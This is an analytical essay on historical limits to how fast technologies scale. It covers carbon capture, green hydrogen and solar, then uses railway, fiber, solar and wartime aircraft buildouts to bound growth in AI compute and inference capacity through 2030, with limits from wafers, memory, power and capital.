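The hydrogen study uses one formula for the whole life of a technology. Kazlou and colleagues instead divided the growth of carbon capture into phases and tested each separately, because different things limit growth at different times. Early on, growth depends mainly on whether companies finish their projects. Later, it depends on how fast a working industry can expand, and eventually on the size of its market.

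| Phase | Measure | Case that sets the limit | Limit for carbon capture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To 2030 | Announced plans and their failure rate | US nuclear plants, 1972–1982 | 0.37 billion tonnes a year in 2030 |
| 2030–2040 | Average growth over ten years, starting from equal market penetration | Nuclear power worldwide, 28% a year | 4.3 billion tonnes a year in 2040 |
| After 2040 | Largest yearly addition as a share of the market | Nuclear power worldwide, 1.45% in 1984 | About 0.3 billion tonnes of new capacity each year |

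For the first phase, the calculation is

capacity in 2030 = capacity today + planned capacity × (1 − plan failure rate)

At the time of the study, the world could capture about 0.04 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and companies planned to add about 0.3 billion. But companies had built only 12% of the carbon capture capacity they planned between 1972 and 2017. If they built the same share of the new plans, capacity in 2030 would be only 0.07 billion tonnes a year.

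That failure rate may be too high for the newer plans, which cover more industries. Many of the old plans were for power stations, where over 90% failed. When the researchers weighted each industry's past failure rate by its share of the new plans, the overall rate fell to 76%. Their most optimistic rate was 45%, from American nuclear plants. Britain's railway mania had a similar rate, at most 46%.

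The upper limit for 2030 assumes that planned capacity doubles to 0.6 billion tonnes by 2025 and applies the 45% failure rate. That gives 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.55, or 0.37 billion tonnes, about five times the pessimistic figure.

For the second phase, the researchers compared 0.37 billion tonnes with the potential market, which they put at 21 billion tonnes of emissions a year. It is 1.8% of that market, so they used the growth of nuclear power in the decade after it reached 1.8% of its own eventual market. In the third phase, nuclear power's peak additions of 1.45% of the market would equal about 0.3 billion tonnes of new capture capacity a year. In the typical climate scenario, additions peak at 0.4 to 0.5 billion tonnes a year.

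The researchers applied these limits to 641 scenarios collected by the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel. Each scenario describes a way to limit global warming to about 1.5 °C or 2 °C.

| Share of scenarios that pass | 1.5 °C | 2 °C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 limit | 24% | 58% |
| 2030 and 2040 limits | 10% | 44% |
| All three limits | 4% | 14% |

Ten percent of the scenarios pass every test. Almost all of these store less than 600 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2100, whereas some of the others store more than 1,400 billion. Most of the 1.5 °C scenarios fail at the first step, because they need more capacity by 2030 than companies are likely to finish.

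### What happened to the hydrogen plans

It is too early to check the carbon capture limits, but several years of hydrogen data are available. *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap* (Odenweller and Ueckerdt) compared the plans companies had announced by 2021 with what they built. The table adds the path that the 2022 study's average inputs imply. The actual figure for 2024 comes from Ecogeneration, and the one for 2025 comes from the IEA's *Global Hydrogen Review 2026*.

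| Year | Capacity if companies had kept to their 2021 plans, gigawatts | Average inputs of the 2022 study, gigawatts | Actual capacity, gigawatts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 2.8 | – | 0.62 |
| 2023 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 0.92 |
| 2024 | – | 4.9 | 2 |
| 2025 | – | 6.7 | More than 4 |

These totals include older plants, so they make the new projects look more successful than they were. Companies had planned to add 4.3 gigawatts in 2023 but added 0.3, or 7% of the plan. Hardly any of the added capacity came from projects on the 2021 list. Of the capacity on that list, 86% was delayed and 14% disappeared from the database.

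The 93% shortfall in 2023 includes late projects that may still open, so it isn't comparable with carbon capture's 88% failure rate. In a forecast of capacity for a particular year, though, a delay past that year has the same effect as a cancellation.

The 2022 study set its starting point too high, even after heavily discounting companies' plans. Actual capacity in 2023 was below 1.02 gigawatts, the lowest value in any of the study's runs. That minimum assumed that companies would finish everything under construction on time. But only 8% of the capacity due to open in 2023 opened on schedule, counting only projects that were under construction or had a final investment decision in 2022.

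Growth since then has been much faster than the study's average of 39% a year, with capacity roughly doubling in both 2024 and 2025. As a result, the study's average path went from almost four times too high in 2023 to at most 1.7 times too high in 2025. But the doublings started from a tiny base and depended on a few large projects. China accounted for nearly three-quarters of new installations in 2025, according to GreentechLead. The IEA counts more than 2.5 gigawatts under construction for 2026, which would mean growth of about 1.6× if companies finish on time.

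The study's main conclusion, that the official targets were out of reach, has held up well. Europe had just over 0.6 gigawatts of electrolyser capacity in December 2025, a tenth of the EU's 2024 target, according to Hydrogen Europe's *Electrolytic hydrogen project developments* (2026). The IEA estimates from final investment decisions that world capacity could reach 26 gigawatts by 2030, Argus Media reports. That is somewhat below the 35 gigawatts that result from the study's average inputs, and less than a tenth of the 300 gigawatts that companies had announced.

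Companies have also scaled back their plans. The amount of low-emissions hydrogen that announced projects could produce annually by 2030 fell from 49 million tonnes to 37 million in one year, according to DevelopmentAid's *Clean hydrogen growth slows but expansion continues*. The IEA's 2026 review put it at 27 million.

The main problem was cost. Odenweller and Ueckerdt estimate that green hydrogen cost more than seven times as much as natural gas in 2024, and few customers were willing to sign contracts. Without a carbon price, building every electrolyser announced for 2030 would take about $1.3 trillion in subsidies, but governments had announced about $0.3 trillion.

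### Forecasts of solar power were too low

Solar forecasters made the opposite mistake and underestimated growth. For years, the main scenarios in the IEA's *World Energy Outlook* showed yearly solar installations staying roughly level, while actual installations kept rising. A 2010 forecast that the world would keep adding 17 gigawatts a year would have been too low by a factor of more than seven for 2020.

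The IEA wasn't alone in underestimating renewables. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) write in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that most models of the energy economy underestimated both how quickly renewable power would get cheaper and how quickly companies would install it. These errors reinforce each other. If a model has solar panel prices falling too slowly, it will also have too few people buying panels, so manufacturers in the model will gain less of the experience that helps them cut costs.

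Whether forecasts are too high or too low seems to depend on the kind of technology. EEPower's *Study spots gaps in renewable energy transition modeling* describes research co-led by Felix Creutzig, which found that solar and wind power consistently beat the models' assumptions, while bioenergy, with or without carbon capture, fell short. Odenweller and Ueckerdt likewise note that plans for complex plants that need custom engineering fail at high rates, but plans for wind and solar power do not. Electrolysers are partly standardized. Factories can mass-produce the stack, which splits the water, but the rest of the plant needs more design work for each site.

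### Objections to the method

The results of both studies depend on which past cases the researchers chose. Kazlou and colleagues left sulfur scrubbers out of their main analysis, although they remove a pollutant from power-plant exhaust and technically resemble the carbon-capture step. Scrubbers spread faster than nuclear power, so including them would have raised the share of 1.5 °C scenarios that pass the first two tests from 10% to 18%.

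The researchers reply that scrubbers are a poor match for the whole carbon capture system, since they need no pipelines or underground storage and don't face the same public opposition. They also tried 36 combinations of assumptions. Under the most generous combination, in which every planned project succeeds and carbon capture grows as fast as scrubbers did, about half of the scenarios pass. The share that passes therefore depends heavily on the chosen cases, but many scenarios fail even under assumptions that the researchers call highly unrealistic.

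Survivorship bias is another problem. Wind, solar and nuclear power all became large industries, so their growth rates show only how fast a technology grows if it succeeds, and many don't. In the hydrogen study, even the slowest run has an early growth rate of 15% a year, so electrolysers don't fail completely in any run. Odenweller and colleagues acknowledge that their probabilities assume continued government support and growing demand. Kazlou and colleagues partly address the bias by counting failed projects in the first phase, but after 2030 they too rely on technologies that succeeded.

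This bias matters less for an upper limit than for a forecast. Including failed technologies would lower the average growth rate but wouldn't change the fastest one. The 4.3 billion tonnes for carbon capture in 2040 is therefore a reasonable estimate of the maximum, but not of the most likely outcome.

Past growth also reflects how much customers and governments wanted at the time, so an industry might have been able to build faster than it did. Odenweller and colleagues accept this, writing that while hydrogen remains uncompetitive, historical growth rates mainly stand in for past policy support and don't necessarily indicate future potential. Their second set of runs is partly an answer to this objection, and the jump from 0.2% to 49% shows how much the estimate depends on whether past growth rates are treated as limits.

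Electrolyser makers could build much faster than they do. By the end of 2025 their factories could make nearly 58 gigawatts a year, according to Argus Media's *Green H2 electrolyser sector enters consolidation* (2026), but they made less than 5 gigawatts that year. A researcher who used the growth in electrolyser production to estimate how fast factories can expand would greatly underestimate it.

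Other critics object to the statistics. *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling* (Baumgärtner, Way and colleagues, 2024) argues that forecasts in this field often overfit, meaning that the curve follows random variation in the data, and often use data selectively. *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power* (Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues, 2021) fitted S-curves to national records and identified countries where growth had already stopped accelerating. *Dynamic models for clean energy technology diffusion and improvement* (Baumgärtner, 2025) finds no reliable sign yet of when solar and wind power will stop growing exponentially worldwide.

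Odenweller and colleagues avoided estimating a ceiling from recent data because a temporary slump caused by a recession or a change in subsidies could look like the top of the growth curve. Taking the ceiling from policy targets and climate scenarios avoids that error but makes the long-term results depend on those targets.

The third carbon capture test uses the same measure of peak growth as Cherp and colleagues. The statistical objection is weaker there because the limit comes from nuclear power, which grew fastest in 1984. With four decades of later data, that peak is much easier to locate than the peak of an industry that is still expanding.

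Three of the same researchers have since worked on a new model of wind and solar power. One of them, Jessica Jewell, said in Chalmers' *Computational “time machine” shows solar and wind on track for 2°C target* that "it's long been a joke how bad technology forecasts are." Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues found in *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth* that countries typically go through long periods of fairly steady growth, interrupted by sudden bursts that a single smooth S-curve doesn't have. In the new model's central projection, wind and solar power grow about as fast as in scenarios that limit warming to 2 °C, but too slowly for 1.5 °C.

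## What the past cases imply for yearly growth in AI inference capacity

The table below compares the earlier buildouts. It leaves out TSMC's packaging lines and the recent growth of data centers because both are part of the AI buildout. Figures for a network or for capacity are totals for everything in place, while figures for additions or output cover one year's production.

| Case | Years from clear demand to rapid building | Fastest physical growth per year | How long it lasted | What stopped it | What stood unused |
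| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British railways, 1844–1850 | About 2 | Network 1.35×, additions 1.9× on average | 4 years | Investors lost confidence | New lines earned 50–75% of the promised revenue |
| American railroads, 1865–1873 | Unclear | Network 1.10× on average | 7 years | Bond sales failed | No good figure |
| American power stations, 1902–1932 | Decades | Capacity 1.22× in 1925, 1.13× on average | 25 years | Demand fell after 1929 | Stations ran at 26% of their maximum |
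| Gas turbines, around 2000 | Unclear | No good figure | A few years | Demand stalled | Much of the new factory capacity |
| Long-distance fiber, 1996–2001 | 1–2 | Fiber miles 1.5–1.7× | 3–4 years | Prices collapsed and carriers went bankrupt | 75–90% of strands |
| Silicon wafers, 2000–2022 | 3–5 for a new fab | Shipments 1.045× on average | 22 years | Repeated gluts | Shipments fell 30% in 2001 |
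| Hyperscale cloud servers, 2010–2015 | Unclear | Servers just under 1.2× | At least 5 years | Nothing | Servers were about 55% idle |
| American military aircraft, 1940–1944 | About 1 | Output 3.2× in 1941, 2.8× on average | 3 years | Spare workers and factories ran out | Output fell 98% by 1946 |
| Solar panels, 2001–2011 | Unclear | Additions almost 1.6× on average | 10 years | Subsidy cuts | Half of China's panel factories in 2024 |

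The waiting times are rough because demand rarely becomes clear on a particular day. For the British railways, the wait starts with the savings boom of 1843 and 1844 and ends in 1846, when the network grew 1.24×.

Among the peacetime industries, solar sustained fast growth the longest. Railway additions grew faster, but for only four years. Fiber additions may have grown as fast as railway additions. Carriers added an average of about twelve times as many long-distance fiber miles a year between 1997 and 2001 as in 1996, if the two counts are comparable. Additions that doubled every year would produce that average.

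In most of these cases, growth stopped because customers or investors pulled back. Only aircraft production clearly ran short of workers and factories. The peacetime rates are therefore strong evidence of how fast infrastructure normally grows, but weaker evidence of how fast it can grow.

### The four factors

Growth in inference capacity is a product:

growth in inference capacity = growth in watts of hardware × growth in computing per watt × extra growth from better memory and links × growth from serving software

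The inference that companies actually run also depends on how they divide their chips:

growth in inference run = growth in inference capacity × growth in the share of hardware used for inference

Past buildouts can bound only the growth in watts, so the other factors need their own trends.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that performance per watt in the leading machines grew 1.34× a year from 2019 to 2025. That is close to the 1.4× for all AI chips sold between 2024 and 2025. The number of chips in these machines grew 1.6× a year, which matches solar's pace, and performance per chip also grew 1.6×. Their power grew faster than their chip count, at 2.0× a year. The scenarios below use watts and assume that computing per watt keeps improving 1.4× a year.

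In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI computing power was growing 3.4× a year and its memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips can read their memory, 4.1×. Both figures are probably too high to project forward, because the 2023 surge raised the long-run trend. Their ratio is more useful, and suggests that memory bandwidth has been growing about 1.2× a year relative to computing power. In the year to mid-2026, capacity for running agents outgrew computing power by a larger factor, 1.8 (4.6 ÷ 2.6). That gap can't last, because once memory is fast enough, capacity is limited by how fast chips can do arithmetic.

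**Serving software.** Software can keep more of a chip busy. Reading a request and writing the reply strain different parts of the chip, so a server that does one after the other always leaves part of the chip idle. With chunked prefill, the server reads the next batch of requests while it writes replies to the current one. In Epoch AI's model, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips serving 869 users at once needs about 2.2 seconds per batch without the overlap and 1.3 seconds with it, which makes it 1.7 times as fast.

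Another technique, speculative decoding, uses a small model to predict several tokens ahead. The main model checks all the predictions in one pass and keeps the correct ones, so it reads its weights from memory less often. This can triple the speed of generating text, but it doesn't speed up processing the input, so total output rises 1.6× to 2×.

Most large providers probably use speculative decoding already, so they already have its gain. Chips in use reach only 65% of their stated arithmetic speed and 30% of their memory bandwidth, so perfect software would raise output by at most 1.5× where arithmetic is the limit and 3.3× where memory bandwidth is. New methods that reduce the work per token could raise output beyond these limits. These are one-time improvements with no obvious yearly rate, so the scenarios hold software constant.

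**The share used for inference.** Moving chips to inference gives only a one-time increase, and OpenAI could at most double its inference that way. In their revenue estimate, Li and Bye assumed that only 20% of all AI computing power serves paying customers. That figure is a cautious assumption rather than a measurement, but if it were accurate, companies could raise paid inference fivefold without buying more chips.

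### The starting point at the end of 2026

The AI chips sold in 2025 need about 15 gigawatts of electrical capacity. If sales of computing power grew 2.5× in 2026 and computing power per watt improved 1.4×, sales measured in watts grew 1.8×, to about 27 gigawatts. The big technology companies plan to raise capital spending by up to 1.8×, which suggests the same growth rate.

The chips that Epoch AI's sales table lists for 2022 through 2025 have a total rated power of about 13 gigawatts, with the missing last quarter of 2025 filled in at that year's average rate. Data centers draw roughly twice the rated power of their chips, so these chips need about 26 gigawatts. Adding the 27 gigawatts for 2026 gives about 53 gigawatts by the end of that year. This total could easily be off by 25%, but such an error would affect the growth factors below much less than the gigawatt figures.

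### If chip sales stop growing

If companies sell as much computing power in each year from 2027 to 2030 as they did in 2026, the stock grows 3.4-fold over those four years. After a long run of 2.5× yearly growth, the stock at the end of 2026 is 1.67 times that year's sales. Each later year adds the same amount, so the stock rises to 2.67, 3.67, 4.67 and then 5.67 times 2026 sales. It grows 1.6× in 2027, about 1.4× in 2028, 1.3× in 2029 and 1.2× in 2030.

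If chip sales stay flat in watts, the slowdown is milder, because each year's chips still do 1.4 times as much computing per watt as the previous year's. Annual sales of computing power are then 1.4, 1.96, 2.74 and 3.84 times the starting year's, and the stock grows sevenfold by the end of 2030.

Retirements greatly affect how fast the stock of computing power grows. If chips last exactly four years and sales of computing power are flat, the stock grows 1.6× in 2027, 1.3× in 2028 and 1.2× in 2029. In 2030 it doesn't grow, because companies retire the large 2026 cohort and buy an equal amount of new hardware.

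Chip sales could fall rather than stay flat, as British railway additions did when they halved in a single year. If chip sales halved in 2027, the stock of computing power would still grow 1.3× that year, ignoring retirements.

A stall in 2027 looks unlikely on current evidence, though. TSMC's C.C. Wei said in June 2026 that "customer demand has outstripped what we can supply" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). Epoch AI reports that the number of tokens Google processes has been growing about 10× a year, as has one estimate for all providers. Demand for hardware is growing more slowly, because some of those tokens come from small, cheap models, but its growth would still have to slow enormously before builders ran out of customers.

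### If AI grows like the best peacetime cases

If AI chip sales, measured in watts, grew at solar's 1.6× a year from 2027, they would rise from 27 gigawatts to 43, 69, 111 and then 177 in 2030. With 1.4× more computing per watt each year, sales of computing power would grow

1.6 × 1.4 = 2.24× a year

and the stock would grow slightly faster at first, at about 2.3×. For agents and other work that depends on memory, the extra factor of 1.2 would bring growth in inference capacity to about 2.7× a year.

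At the railways' rate of 1.9×, sales of computing power would grow 2.7× a year, and sales would reach 352 gigawatts in 2030.

AI hardware has been growing about 2.5× a year, which is between these two results, so the AI buildout is already about as fast as the best peacetime cases. Continuing at this pace through 2030 would match the railway mania's best four years, after several years of very fast growth. Anyone who expects growth to speed up needs a reason to think AI will outpace every peacetime industry in the table.

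### Wartime growth, or every advanced wafer

At the wartime aircraft factories' rate of 2.8× a year, AI chip sales would reach 76 gigawatts in 2027, 212 in 2028 and 593 in 2029.

The supply of advanced logic wafers could support wartime growth in AI capacity for only two years. The 12% of these wafers that went to AI in 2025 made chips that need about 15 gigawatts of power, so the whole supply would have been enough for about 125 gigawatts. If the supply grows 1.2× a year, as the planned number of EUV machines suggests, it will be enough for 216 gigawatts in 2028, 259 in 2029 and 311 in 2030. Wartime growth would take 98% of the supply in 2028 and more than twice the supply in 2029.

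The slower way to reach the same limit is for AI to outbid other customers over several years. AI's wafer use grew about 1.8× in 2026 if it kept pace with watts, so its share rose to roughly

12% × 1.8 ÷ 1.2 = 18%

Moving all the remaining wafers to AI would multiply AI's supply by 5.6, but this could happen only once. Spread over three years, it would multiply AI's wafers by 1.8 a year. New machines would multiply them by another 1.2 a year, for total growth of 2.1× a year. With better chips as well, sales of computing power would grow about 3× a year until 2029. After that, there would be no wafers left to move, and AI's supply would grow only 1.2× a year.

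AI's current share of TSMC's wafers is the least reliable number here. AI chips accounted for around a third of TSMC's revenue in mid-2026 (Morgan, 2026, *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues*). Revenue overstates AI's use of wafers, since it includes packaging and TSMC charges more for its newest processes. But if AI did use a third of the wafers, its share could only triple, which is growth of 1.4× a year over three years.

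AI chip designers are also moving to the newest processes. Google's TPU v7 and AMD's MI350 are 3-nanometer chips, whereas Nvidia's Blackwell uses an older process. Sohail (2026) reports in *TSMC’s 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers* that TSMC's 3-nanometer output has reached as many as 175,000 wafers a month, or 2.1 million a year. At the 2025 ratio of wafers to power, that is enough for chips that need about 80 gigawatts.

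Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that Nvidia and Apple hold most of TSMC's advanced capacity, and that Amazon's chip designers recently got more of the 3-nanometer lines. To take all of the advanced capacity, AI companies would have to displace Apple, which can pay a lot for the chip in an expensive phone.

The next table lists each path in gigawatts of electrical capacity needed by the chips sold that year. The last three rows are ceilings.

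| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat sales in watts | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Solar's rate, 1.6× | 43 | 69 | 111 | 177 |
| British railways' rate, 1.9× | 51 | 97 | 185 | 352 |
| AI takes all advanced wafers by 2029 | 57 | 122 | 259 | 311 |
| Aircraft rate, 2.8× for three years | 76 | 212 | 593 | – |
| Ceiling: all advanced wafers | 180 | 216 | 259 | 311 |
| Ceiling: all memory, if supply grows 1.2× a year | 65 | 78 | 93 | 112 |
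| Ceiling: all memory, if supply grows 1.4× a year | 76 | 106 | 148 | 207 |

These are the resulting growth factors for the world's stock of AI computing power, assuming no retirements. The railway and aircraft paths follow the wafer ceiling once they reach it, but no path accounts for the memory ceilings.

| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Growth over four years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
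| Flat sales in computing power | 1.6× | 1.4× | 1.3× | 1.2× | 3.4× |
| Flat sales in watts | 1.8× | 1.6× | 1.5× | 1.5× | 7× |
| Solar's rate | 2.3× | 2.3× | 2.3× | 2.2× | 27× |
| British railways' rate | 2.6× | 2.6× | 2.7× | 2.5× | 45× |
| AI takes all advanced wafers by 2029 | 2.8× | 2.9× | 3.0× | 2.1× | 50× |
| Aircraft rate | 3.4× | 3.8× | 2.3× | 1.9× | 55× |

The three fastest paths end up close together because they all reach the limit on wafer supply by 2030. A wartime effort would deliver computing power about a year sooner, but it wouldn't add much to the total at the end of the decade unless it also sped up the production of EUV machines.

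### Memory is tighter than wafers

AI orders take about half of the world's memory capacity, so at most 54 gigawatts of AI chips could have been sold in 2026, instead of 27. The memory ceilings in the table start from 54 gigawatts and assume that the memory capacity needed per watt of AI chips stays the same.

If memory supply grows 1.2× a year, even solar's growth rate becomes infeasible in 2029, when AI would need enough memory for 111 gigawatts and the world's entire supply would be enough for 93. If supply grows 1.4× a year, solar's rate is feasible through 2030, but the railways' rate becomes infeasible in 2029. The aircraft rate would use the world's entire memory supply in its first year, even if supply grows 1.4× a year.

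If every memory chip made from 2027 onward went to AI, leaving none for phones or laptops, the stock of AI computing power would grow 22-fold to 35-fold by the end of 2030, an average of 2.2× to 2.4× a year. This is the lowest of the factory ceilings and is below the current growth rate.

The memory ceiling is also less certain than the wafer ceiling. The half of memory supply attributed to AI includes orders for future delivery, so AI's actual use may be lower. Memory makers are earning huge margins and may expand faster than 1.4× a year, though new factories take years to build. But recent AI chips have been using more memory per watt, which would lower the ceiling.

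### Power and money

The IEA is in effect forecasting that yearly AI chip sales, measured in watts, will stop growing. With sales flat at 27 gigawatts a year, AI's power needs would grow by 135 gigawatts between the end of 2025 and the end of 2030 if no chips retired, or by about 80 if chips lasted four years and new ones took over their power connections. The IEA's projection implies growth of about 88 gigawatts for AI over the same period, assuming that AI accounts for three-quarters of all data center growth and that data centers use half of their connected capacity.

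Growing at solar's rate would require far more, about 400 gigawatts of new capacity from 2027 through 2030. At 50% use, that is 200 gigawatts of continuous power, or 50 gigawatts added each year. China's 2025 solar installations alone will supply about 43 gigawatts, so the world can build power plants at roughly this speed.

But the plants are not where most AI computing power has gone. The United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Bogaart and colleagues. If that split continued, the United States would need almost 290 gigawatts of new data center capacity in four years, about four times what the Berkeley Lab forecast implies.

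Flexible data centers could cover part of the gap. The Dwarkesh Podcast piece cites a Duke study that found the American grid could accept 76 gigawatts of data centers if they cut their power use 0.25% of the time, or about 22 hours a year. At solar's rate, the United States would use up that capacity by the end of 2028.

Workers may also run short. The 1.2-gigawatt Abilene site employs more than 5,000 construction workers. At that ratio, building 177 gigawatts at once would take about 740,000 people worldwide. The United States has about 800,000 electricians and 8 million construction workers, so it could probably find its share, but only by drawing many of them away from building houses and factories.

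Money is likely to become a problem before labor does. The Dwarkesh Podcast piece estimates that $2 trillion of AI capital spending in 2030 would buy about 66 gigawatts, or about $30 billion per gigawatt. At that price, growing at solar's rate would cost $1.3 trillion in 2027, $2.1 trillion in 2028, $3.3 trillion in 2029 and $5.3 trillion in 2030. British railway spending at its peak, as a share of GDP, would equal about $2.3 trillion in the United States today, enough for 77 gigawatts a year. At solar's rate, AI spending would pass that level in 2029.

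AI companies can raise money outside the United States, so this isn't a hard ceiling. Epoch AI puts AI capital spending in 2026 at close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. The 2030 bill would be 4% to 5% of world output. Investors would be unlikely to pay that unless AI was already earning trillions of dollars or visibly speeding up economic growth.

### Published forecasts to 2030

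The published forecasts measure different things, so the last column gives a rough conversion to growth in computing power.

| Forecast | What it measures | Growth per year | Implied growth in computing power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Tokens from a fixed model, to 2032 | 3.4× | Up to 3.4× |
| Pilz and colleagues | Power of the largest AI supercomputer, to 2030 | 2.0× | 2.5× |
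| TSMC | Its revenue from AI, 2026–2030 | Just under 1.6× | 2.3× |
| Smith and colleagues | AI chips shipped in the United States, 2024–2030 | 1.18× | 1.9× |
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Gigawatts added in 2030, compared with 27 in 2026 | 1.25× | 1.75× |
| IEA | Electricity for all data centers, 2025–2030 | 1.16× | 1.5–1.8× |

Matching Epoch AI's figure of 3.4× growth a year through 2030 would take nearly all of the world's advanced wafers, plus another 1.3× a year from memory and software. This is possible, but a lot would have to go right.

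TSMC's forecast deserves more weight than the others because the company uses it to decide how many fabs to build. In January 2026 TSMC said it expected AI revenue to grow by a mid-to-high 50s percentage each year through 2030. In July Wei wouldn't give a new number but said growth was getting "stronger and stronger and stronger," Morgan reports.

Converting revenue growth to growth in computing power requires the trend in computing power per dollar. Epoch AI found that computing power per dollar spent on AI chips has grown 1.45× a year since 2023, or 1.49× after adjusting for inflation (90% confidence interval 1.36× to 1.66×). Multiplying revenue growth of 1.57× by 1.45× gives 2.3× a year, the same as solar's rate. If TSMC raises its prices, the same revenue will represent fewer wafers and the true figure will be lower.

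That trend is also uneven from year to year. Chips bought in 2024 delivered 23% more per dollar than chips bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 delivered 91% more than those bought in 2024. Forecasts for a single year can therefore be badly wrong even if the long-run trend holds.

Pilz and colleagues extrapolated the growth of the largest machines to June 2030 and projected a site with two million chips, $200 billion of hardware and a 9-gigawatt power supply. They expect power to be the main constraint. The site would have the computing power of about 20 million H100s, as much as all the AI chips sold in the world by the end of 2025. On the solar path, that would be about 2% of the world's total, the same share as the largest site had in 2025, so the two projections are consistent.

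The Dwarkesh Podcast forecast from 2025 assumed that capital spending would grow about 40% a year, but spending grew much faster in 2026. Even in the forecast's scenario where AI automation speeds up the economy, the leading company doesn't reach Sam Altman's goal of adding a gigawatt every week until 2036.

OpenAI plans to grow faster in the near term. It expects its data center capacity to reach the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts, its capacity in watts would grow 2.5× a year, faster than the railways' rate. But OpenAI would need only about a seventh of the hardware sold in 2026 and 2027 on the solar path.

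### Which limits are firm

The results for flat sales are arithmetic, so they hold whichever past cases a forecaster prefers. The same is true of the rule that AI companies can take other customers' wafers and memory only once, and can move chips from training to inference only once.

The factory ceilings are fairly firm for 2027 and 2028, because a fab that isn't already under construction will contribute little by then. They are much less firm for 2030, when supply could be well above the numbers in the table if chipmakers and ASML commit to faster expansion in the next year or two. TSMC, for example, hasn't set a schedule for the four fabs it most recently added to its Arizona plans.

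The 1.6× figure comes from solar, and other cases give very different results. American power stations in their best year would imply physical growth of 1.22× and growth in computing power of 1.7×. Fiber would imply growth in computing power of 2.8×, if its additions really did double every year. Solar seems the best match of the three because factories mass-produce both panels and chips, but it would be reasonable to choose another case.

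The result is less sensitive to the trend in chip design. If computing per watt improved 1.3× a year instead of 1.4×, solar's rate would give 2.1× growth a year, and at 1.5× it would give 2.4×. For planning through 2030, a sensible high estimate is 2.3× growth in computing power a year. Growth of 3× a year is possible for two or three years if AI takes most of the chips that now go into other products and memory makers also expand much faster than expected.

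## Where the AI buildout differs from the earlier ones

The 2.3× estimate assumes that companies add AI hardware about as fast as the solar industry added panels in its best decade. But AI hardware differs from solar panels, railways and fiber in ways that could make the estimate too low or too high.

### Better chips in the same buildings

AI chips do about 1.4 times as much computing per watt each year as they did the year before, whereas railway track changed little. The 2.3× estimate already includes that gain, but better chips also help companies add computing when power or construction workers are in short supply. A company that replaces three-year-old chips with new ones gets about 2.7 times the computing (1.4³) from the same building and grid connection.

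This raises the low end of the range more than the high end. If companies stopped building data centers but replaced a quarter of their chips every year, their computing power would eventually grow 1.4× a year.

### Customers who are already connected

American factories took 30 years to go from 5% to 82% electric power, largely because owners had to rebuild them. People use AI through the phones, computers and internet connections they already have, so demand can jump as soon as a better model comes out.

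That makes slow customers less likely to hold back growth, but it doesn't help anyone build faster. Demand can also fall quickly. A company that had rebuilt its factory around electric motors was unlikely to go back to steam, but an AI customer can cancel a subscription or switch to a cheaper model within weeks. Companies may still need years to reorganize their work around AI, and *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites the slow payoff from electric motors as a precedent.

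### A few rich buyers

A handful of companies pay for most AI hardware, and until recently they could do so out of their own profits. Britain's railway promoters, by contrast, submitted about 800 proposals and had to raise money for each one. The AI companies can reserve a factory's output years ahead or pay for a production line themselves, so supply can respond to them faster than it did to hundreds of small railway companies.

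The same concentration makes a sudden stop more likely, because a few boards could cut their orders in the same quarter. Suppliers have also financed some of the demand. Kshirsagar's *Lifespan of AI Chips* compares Nvidia's investments in its customers with the loans that telecom equipment makers gave theirs in the 1990s. Lucent's loans came to $8.1 billion, or 24% of its revenue, and it later wrote off $3.5 billion of them. Nvidia's investments and commitments came to about $110 billion, or 67% of a year's revenue.

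The comparison probably exaggerates Nvidia's exposure, because most of the total is a planned $100 billion investment in OpenAI, and Nvidia can lose only what it has paid. Still, part of the demand for Nvidia's chips depends on Nvidia's own money.

### Paying extra for everything except the chips

In their 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast piece on the buildout, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Romeo Dean, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, make the most detailed case that AI can grow faster than its suppliers usually do.

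Patel and Dean start their argument with chip factories. TSMC invested about $150 billion over five years. If its factories lose their value evenly over five years, they cost about $30 billion a year. Nvidia used roughly 20% of the capacity, or $6 billion worth, and turned it into about $200 billion of revenue in 2025. Nvidia's profit that year could have paid for the previous three years of TSMC's capital spending. Patel and Dean call this a "fab capex overhang," meaning buyers already pay far more for AI hardware than it would cost to build additional factories.

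The gap between Nvidia's revenue and TSMC's investment has persisted. According to Wang and Chen, Nvidia's revenue reached $81.6 billion in one quarter in early 2026, more than TSMC planned to invest in the whole year.

Patel and Dean apply the same reasoning to the rest of the data center. Chips account for 60% to 70% of the cost and power generation for about 7%, so doubling the price of power generation adds about 7% to the total. If AI companies paid $200 billion for the next five years' turbines instead of the expected $100 billion, the extra money would cover 20 years of the turbine makers' capital spending, and the makers could expand without needing demand to last for decades.

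Paying double for power generation can make sense because delay is so expensive. A one-gigawatt data center costs about $30 billion, of which about $20 billion is chips. If the chips lose their value over three years, each month of delay wastes about $540 million. Doubling the cost of power generation adds $2.1 billion, so it pays off if the site opens at least four months earlier.

But buyers can't pay extra for everything at once. If chips make up 65% of the cost, doubling the price of everything else would raise the total by 35%, and buyers would reach the limits of their budgets sooner. Paying extra works best when one or two cheap components are delaying a whole site.

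It also depends on AI earning enough to justify the spending. Patel and Dean estimated that data centers then under construction would have to bring in $400 billion over their lifetimes. OpenAI and Anthropic were on track for $20 billion in combined revenue in 2025, and that revenue had been tripling every year. At that rate, it would pass $400 billion a year in 2028. Patel and Dean suggest that software engineers could be one source of revenue. If all 27 million worldwide used AI agents costing $1,000 a month each, they would spend $324 billion a year.

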